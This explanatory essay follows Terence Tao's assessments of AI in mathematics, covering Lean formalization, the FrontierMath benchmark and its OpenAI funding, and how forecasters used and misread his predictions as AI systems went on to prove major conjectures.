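Lean's guarantee has limits too. The contributors formalized about 600,000 implications and refutations, and programs outside Lean derived the remaining millions from them. More importantly, Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, and only a person can say whether that is the statement they meant. This is easy to get wrong. Participants using automated provers misplaced the "for all" in some inputs and got false proofs of an implication about finite magmas that is still open.

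### What AI added

In November 2023, AI gave Tao modest help with writing proofs in Lean. After he had written one line of Lean, he could describe a similar line in English, and GitHub Copilot would often adapt the first line correctly. For example, once he had formalized a quantity I₁ and an estimate for it, Copilot could produce the matching code for I₂.

A few weeks later he suggested a larger role for LLMs. He had come to see the blueprint as a kind of pseudocode for Lean that humans had to compile. He thought it much more feasible for LLMs to translate English into a blueprint and then the blueprint into Lean than to go from English to Lean in one step. So when he tested o1 in September 2024, he asked it for a breakdown into lemmas rather than a finished proof.

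By May 2025 Tao was posting videos of himself formalizing proofs with AI. In one, he formalized a one-page proof in 33 minutes using Copilot and Canonical, a Lean proof-search tool. He worked line by line, without grasping the structure of the argument. *Using Claude, ChatGPT to Formalise A Theorem About Magmas in Lean* (2025) notes that the theorem, which was about magmas, came from the Equational Theories Project. This was much faster than the 2023 pace of an hour per line. But AI explains only part of the speedup, because Tao had become much more experienced and a proof about magmas needs far less groundwork than one about logarithms and exponents.

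### Checking without understanding

The 33-minute proof also illustrates an objection to the whole approach, which is that someone can certify an argument without understanding it. Refereeing used to provide some checking and some understanding, since a person had to read the argument to approve it.

In December 2024, James Donovan of OpenAI asked Tao about mathematics too sophisticated for humans to verify or make sense of. Tao answered that mathematicians already produce "enormous proofs that no one person understands". Some include huge computer calculations, and others rely on hundreds of earlier papers whose results are taken as given. Mathematicians cope through abstraction, with each understanding one piece and trusting that a person or a computer has dealt with the others. Tao said AI would accelerate this trend, but he did not see "a real phase change". He also expected some mathematicians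 to specialize in turning AI-generated proofs into something more human.

Machine checking addresses trust well, but it does less for understanding. When papers build on one another in the traditional way, somebody once understood each one, but perhaps nobody has understood any of the AI-generated pieces. The Equational Theories Project met a mild form of this problem. Bolan and colleagues acknowledge that by using automated provers early, they may have missed more interesting, human-readable proofs. For one law, they developed some sophisticated theory that simple finite counterexamples later made unnecessary. They write that they would not have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first. In 2026, Tao warned about outcomes without process, which is the same loss on a larger scale.

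### Paying for the tools

Formalization depends on shared libraries and software, but academia seldom rewards people for building them. At the OpenAI event, Tao said that volunteers were doing most of this work, that US federal agencies were only beginning to fund it, and that government might have to take the lead.

Two days later, on 5 December 2024, the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund with $9.2 million in private money, and Tao served as an adviser. The fund offered grants of up to $1 million in four categories: production-quality software, datasets, field building, and "breakthrough ideas". In September 2025 it announced its first 29 awards, worth $18 million, almost twice its initial funding.

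The total later rose to $31.5 million. The release announcing the increase is dated March 2025, six months before the first awards, but it was issued after them, so the year is probably a mistake for 2026.

### Five years or two

In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI asked Tao and three other mathematicians how AI might change their work. Tao thought AI could become useful within around five years for helping mathematicians formalize their own proofs. He imagined writing a paper by explaining the proof to an AI assistant, which would help put it into formal language.

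Less than two years later, OpenAI's models proved a harder result, the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It says roughly that waves can focus very intensely only for a short time, so at a typical moment they focus much less than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. Yang Liang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* for the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that OpenAI obtained an AI-generated proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and completed a Lean version the next day. The Lean version of the Freiman–Ruzsa proof had taken about 20 people three weeks.

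Tao described a tool that would help ordinary mathematicians with proofs they had written themselves, while OpenAI was formalizing its own AI's proof. But the hard part of what he described was turning an informal research proof into Lean, and AI could now do that in a day. By 11 November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, carried the headline that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs was changing mathematics.

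Formalization was still far from universal. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had announced a large release of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems in the release, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Tao's 2024 essay had called a harmful mismatch unlikely, especially when the formal proof closely follows a human-written one. These proofs had no human original to follow, so mathematicians still had to read the statements, even where they could rely on Lean to check the proofs.

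## What did Tao say about FrontierMath, and how did forecasters use Tao's remarks?

People who forecast AI progress want a score they can track from one model to the next. By late 2024 the usual mathematics tests no longer provided a useful one, because the best models scored above 90% on them. Epoch AI therefore worked with more than 60 mathematicians to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems, and launched it on 8 November 2024.

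### The benchmark and Tao's two remarks

A FrontierMath problem asks for an answer that a computer can check, such as a large whole number or an algebraic expression, so nobody has to grade a proof. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson wrote in *FrontierMath* (2024) that someone who guesses without doing the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of being right. They gave six leading models plenty of time to think and let them run Python code, and the best model solved less than 2% of the problems.

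At launch, about a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were in Tier 1, roughly the level of an undergraduate course or the International Mathematical Olympiad. Half were in Tier 2 and a quarter in Tier 3, then the hardest tier. Epoch added the research-level Tier 4 in July 2025.

Tao commented on the benchmark after Epoch had shown him and other Fields Medalists some of what it called the "research-level problems". He was also a contributor. A member of the Lean community (2024) quoted the paper's acknowledgements, which thank Tao for an interview and for several problems. Two of his remarks circulated widely:

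- He called the problems extremely challenging and thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least".
- He said that in the near term there was basically only one way to solve them without a real expert in the area. It was to use "a semi-expert like a graduate student in a related field", perhaps paired with a modern AI and a lot of algebra software.

The first remark is a forecast with a rough date. The second is about who could solve such problems in the meantime, and in it Tao assumes, as in his other predictions, that a person, an AI and conventional software would work together. Neither remark is about the benchmark as a whole. AI World tied the "several years" remark to Tier 3, and Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* likewise says that the mathematicians Epoch interviewed expected the hardest subset to remain unsolved by AI for that long.

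OpenAI paid for the benchmark, which few people knew at the time. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its own record score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the involvement, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

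### The o3 score

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems when given a very large amount of computing power.

Outsiders couldn't see most of the problems, and few could have judged them anyway, so they compared the 25% result with the impressions of famous mathematicians. That day, a journalist who covers the AI industry published an article that set Tao's "several years" beside the reactions of two people who follow AI progress closely. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that the result was far better than the team had expected so soon. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, had expected it to take more than a year. The article said that Tao was talking about the hardest problems, but the 25% was for the whole benchmark, and a reader could easily conclude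 that Tao's forecast had failed in six weeks.

Commenters soon objected, pointing out that Tao had judged the hardest tier and that about a quarter of the problems were much easier. One suspected that o3 had solved the easy quarter and none of the hard problems.

The first half of the objection is right, but the second half probably isn't. According to Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, about 40% of the problems that Epoch had seen models solve were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3 (quoted in Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*). If the same split held for o3, then in a set of 100 problems it would have solved about 10 of the 25 in Tier 1, 12 or 13 of the 50 in Tier 2, and 2 or 3 of the 25 in Tier 3. That is roughly a tenth of the Tier 3 problems, which Tao expected AI to be unable to solve for years.

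Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". This is a weakness of a test that checks only final answers, because a model may spot a pattern in small cases and extrapolate it to the right number without being able to prove anything. Epoch rates each problem for the background it needs, creativity (the hours an expert would take to find the key ideas) and execution (the hours needed to compute the answer after that). Second Thoughts guessed that o3 had scored its 25% by knowing an enormous number of facts and techniques and trying many of them, without much creativity.

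Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch's own results for o3, published on 18 April 2025, were well below OpenAI's figure of 25%. Epoch measured about 10%. There had been a similar gap with the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing, or different problems, since it tested on an earlier set of 180 and Epoch on a later set of 290. None of these would make OpenAI's figure false, but anyone who read 25% as the ability of a model they would soon be able to use was misled.

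In March 2025 a former Olympiad medalist argued that people had changed their minds further than the evidence justified. Glazer had at first expected a model with o3's score to do extremely well at the Olympiad. Yet o3-mini, which had a similar score by OpenAI's account, apparently couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem, and on a Hungarian school competition it did about as well as the country's best 13- or 14-year-olds. The medalist attributed the discrepancy mostly to the answer format, because problems that have a number for an answer and still demand the creativity of a proof are surprisingly hard to write. A published sample problem had contained a nonsensical formula for four months before anyone reported it, so few mathematicians seem to have studied even the public problems closely.

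This was a good argument about what a FrontierMath score meant in March, but a poor guide to what would happen next. Glazer replied that the high-scoring version of o3-mini reasoned for far longer than the public one and was fairly good at catching its own errors. By July, several AI models had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, where they had to write proofs, so the early alarm about o3 was premature by only about seven months.

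### The graduate student remark as evidence

The blogger Scott Alexander also cited Tao's comparison of o1 with a mediocre graduate student in a July 2025 Astral Codex Ten post about AI progress, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Alexander had won a 2022 bet that image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years. In the post, he argues that "real understanding" is only pattern-matching at a deeper level. He writes that GPT-2 could not add 2 and 1 in 2020, and that according to Tao, working with AIs is "now" on par with advising such a student.

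By then the remark was ten months old and OpenAI had released newer models. Alexander quoted Tao's corrected wording, which includes "static simulation of", but left out that the comparison was about a single problem. He also omitted Tao's optimistic guess about the next models, which would have helped his case more than the phrase he quoted.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, answered the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that success on five published prompts showed general mastery. He soon found similar prompts that the same model got wrong, such as a drawing of a one-armed person beside a three-headed bear. Marcus was writing about images and didn't discuss Tao, but his objection also applies to the Tao quotation, since one session on one problem is weak evidence of general ability.

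On a forum where people debate AI risk and forecasts, commenters used Tao's remark to support opposite conclusions. One, replying to doubts that newer models were any better than GPT-4, wrote that Tao had called the earlier models incompetent and o1 mediocre, which would be strange if there were no difference. This is the safest use of the remark, because Tao compared the models directly and found an improvement. Another commenter went further and thought a mediocre student of Tao's was not so far from being better than nearly all human mathematicians. Tao's session with the model is weak support for that view, because the model never found the key ideas.

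A more sceptical commenter replied with the full text, including Tao's clarification about human students. The commenter thought it increasingly plausible that AI would get top marks on FrontierMath Tier 4 without coming close to revolutionizing pure mathematics, and posted this view publicly so they could revisit it later.

### What forecasters expected, and what happened

In a survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Their median prediction was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to an analysis that Epoch AI published with the survey's organizers. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, shows an estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters for its version of the question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

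The survey's respondents had unconventional views about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The organizers also updated the survey's reference figures several weeks after it opened, so some people may have started from the old record of 2% and others from the 24% that the survey listed for o3. Even so, the median forecast was close. It was also compatible with Tao's remarks, since a model can score 40% and still fail on most of the hardest quarter of the problems.

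The match was partly luck, because many of the problems had errors. At launch, Epoch had checked a random sample and found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In June 2026 it released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 that Epoch removed, which left 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. A model can lose a point it deserves when a problem is faulty. In one of the public examples, several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the author had intended a different answer. The scores from 2025 are therefore probably somewhat too low.

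Progress on Tier 4 was slow at first. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best model, o4-mini, solved 3 of the 48 private problems (6.3%). Later that year GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's models did well because the company had seen the answers. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. These numbers are small, but if the model had relied on leaked answers, most of the problems it solved would probably have been among the 28.

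Scores then rose very quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That is 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between strong models. Epoch had changed or removed 19 of the original 50 problems, but these corrections explain only part of the rise.

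Less than two years after Tao predicted that the problems he had been shown would resist AI for "several years at least," AI systems were solving harder ones. People who treated o3's 25% score as a refutation were wrong about what he had said, but they were right that he had underestimated the pace of progress.

### Research without human help

Epoch AI asked all four mathematicians when AI might automate most mathematical research, "discovering and proving novel theorems without human oversight". In the interview in which he discussed formalization, Tao said it was very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. "I don't see that happening", he said, because mathematicians would first need a lot of experience with a hybrid model in which people and AI work together. He agreed that full automation might be possible in theory within a decade, given investment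 on the scale of a "Manhattan project".

Tao's doubts were mainly about the models' training data. In many research areas, only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas. Mathematicians also publish only their best proofs, so the failed attempts that teach a student how to change course never get into the training data. He thought current models were particularly bad at learning from failed approaches.

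Richard Borcherds, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in "about ten years or so". He arrived at this figure by ruling out the next year and judging that it would almost certainly happen within the next hundred. He expected humans and AI to collaborate for only a short time, after which human intervention would make the results worse. Strong chess players had once told Borcherds that computers would never understand certain things about chess, but no such barrier appeared.

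Borcherds and Tao forecast different things. Borcherds gave a central guess, with wide uncertainty, for when AI would be better than people. Tao said that a lesser achievement, AI working unassisted, was unlikely before about 2028. He mentioned a decade only as something an enormous effort might make possible.

Two proofs from November 2026 bear on both. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. It implies that the best standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is never off by much more than the square root of x. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that was found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude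 far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

This is the hybrid model that Tao described, although the AI did much more of the work than he seems to have had in mind. The other proof, of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, comes closer to unassisted research. The conjecture is about computers that answer a yes-or-no question by reading parts of an input. It implies that on most random inputs a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. Such a system presumably has to abandon many failed approaches, which Tao had thought models could not do well.

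Tao's forecast of three to four years runs until late 2027 or 2028, so it can still come true in the sense Epoch asked about. But it already looks too cautious for the part of research that involves proving stated problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that by July 2026 AI had made "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics". Borcherds's guess of about 2034 now looks too late as well, for proofs alone. The sceptical forum commenter's scenario also fared badly, because proofs of famous conjectures followed within about two months of the top marks on Tier 4.

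But people had chosen both of the November problems, and had decided long before that they mattered. FrontierMath doesn't test this kind of judgment, since every problem comes with a precise question and a known answer. Epoch's newer collection of open problems is closer to research, but mathematicians choose those questions too, so an AI could solve all of them without showing that it can think of a question worth years of work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces the collection, estimates that the mathematician best placed to solve a given problem would need anything from a week to ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving it.

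Explaining a proof is also separate work. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read, and a 76,000-line version followed five days later. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof was easier to follow. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

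Most mathematicians who used AI in 2026 were still working in the hybrid way. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Tao co-authored one paper in which AI's contribution was clearly substantial. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 6, 10 and 15, in which no number divides another. Output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested a new method for bounding certain sums over these sets. Mathematicians had apparently overlooked it since Erdős first studied the question in 1935. Tao, Jared Lichtman and their colleagues developed the method and found several other uses for it.
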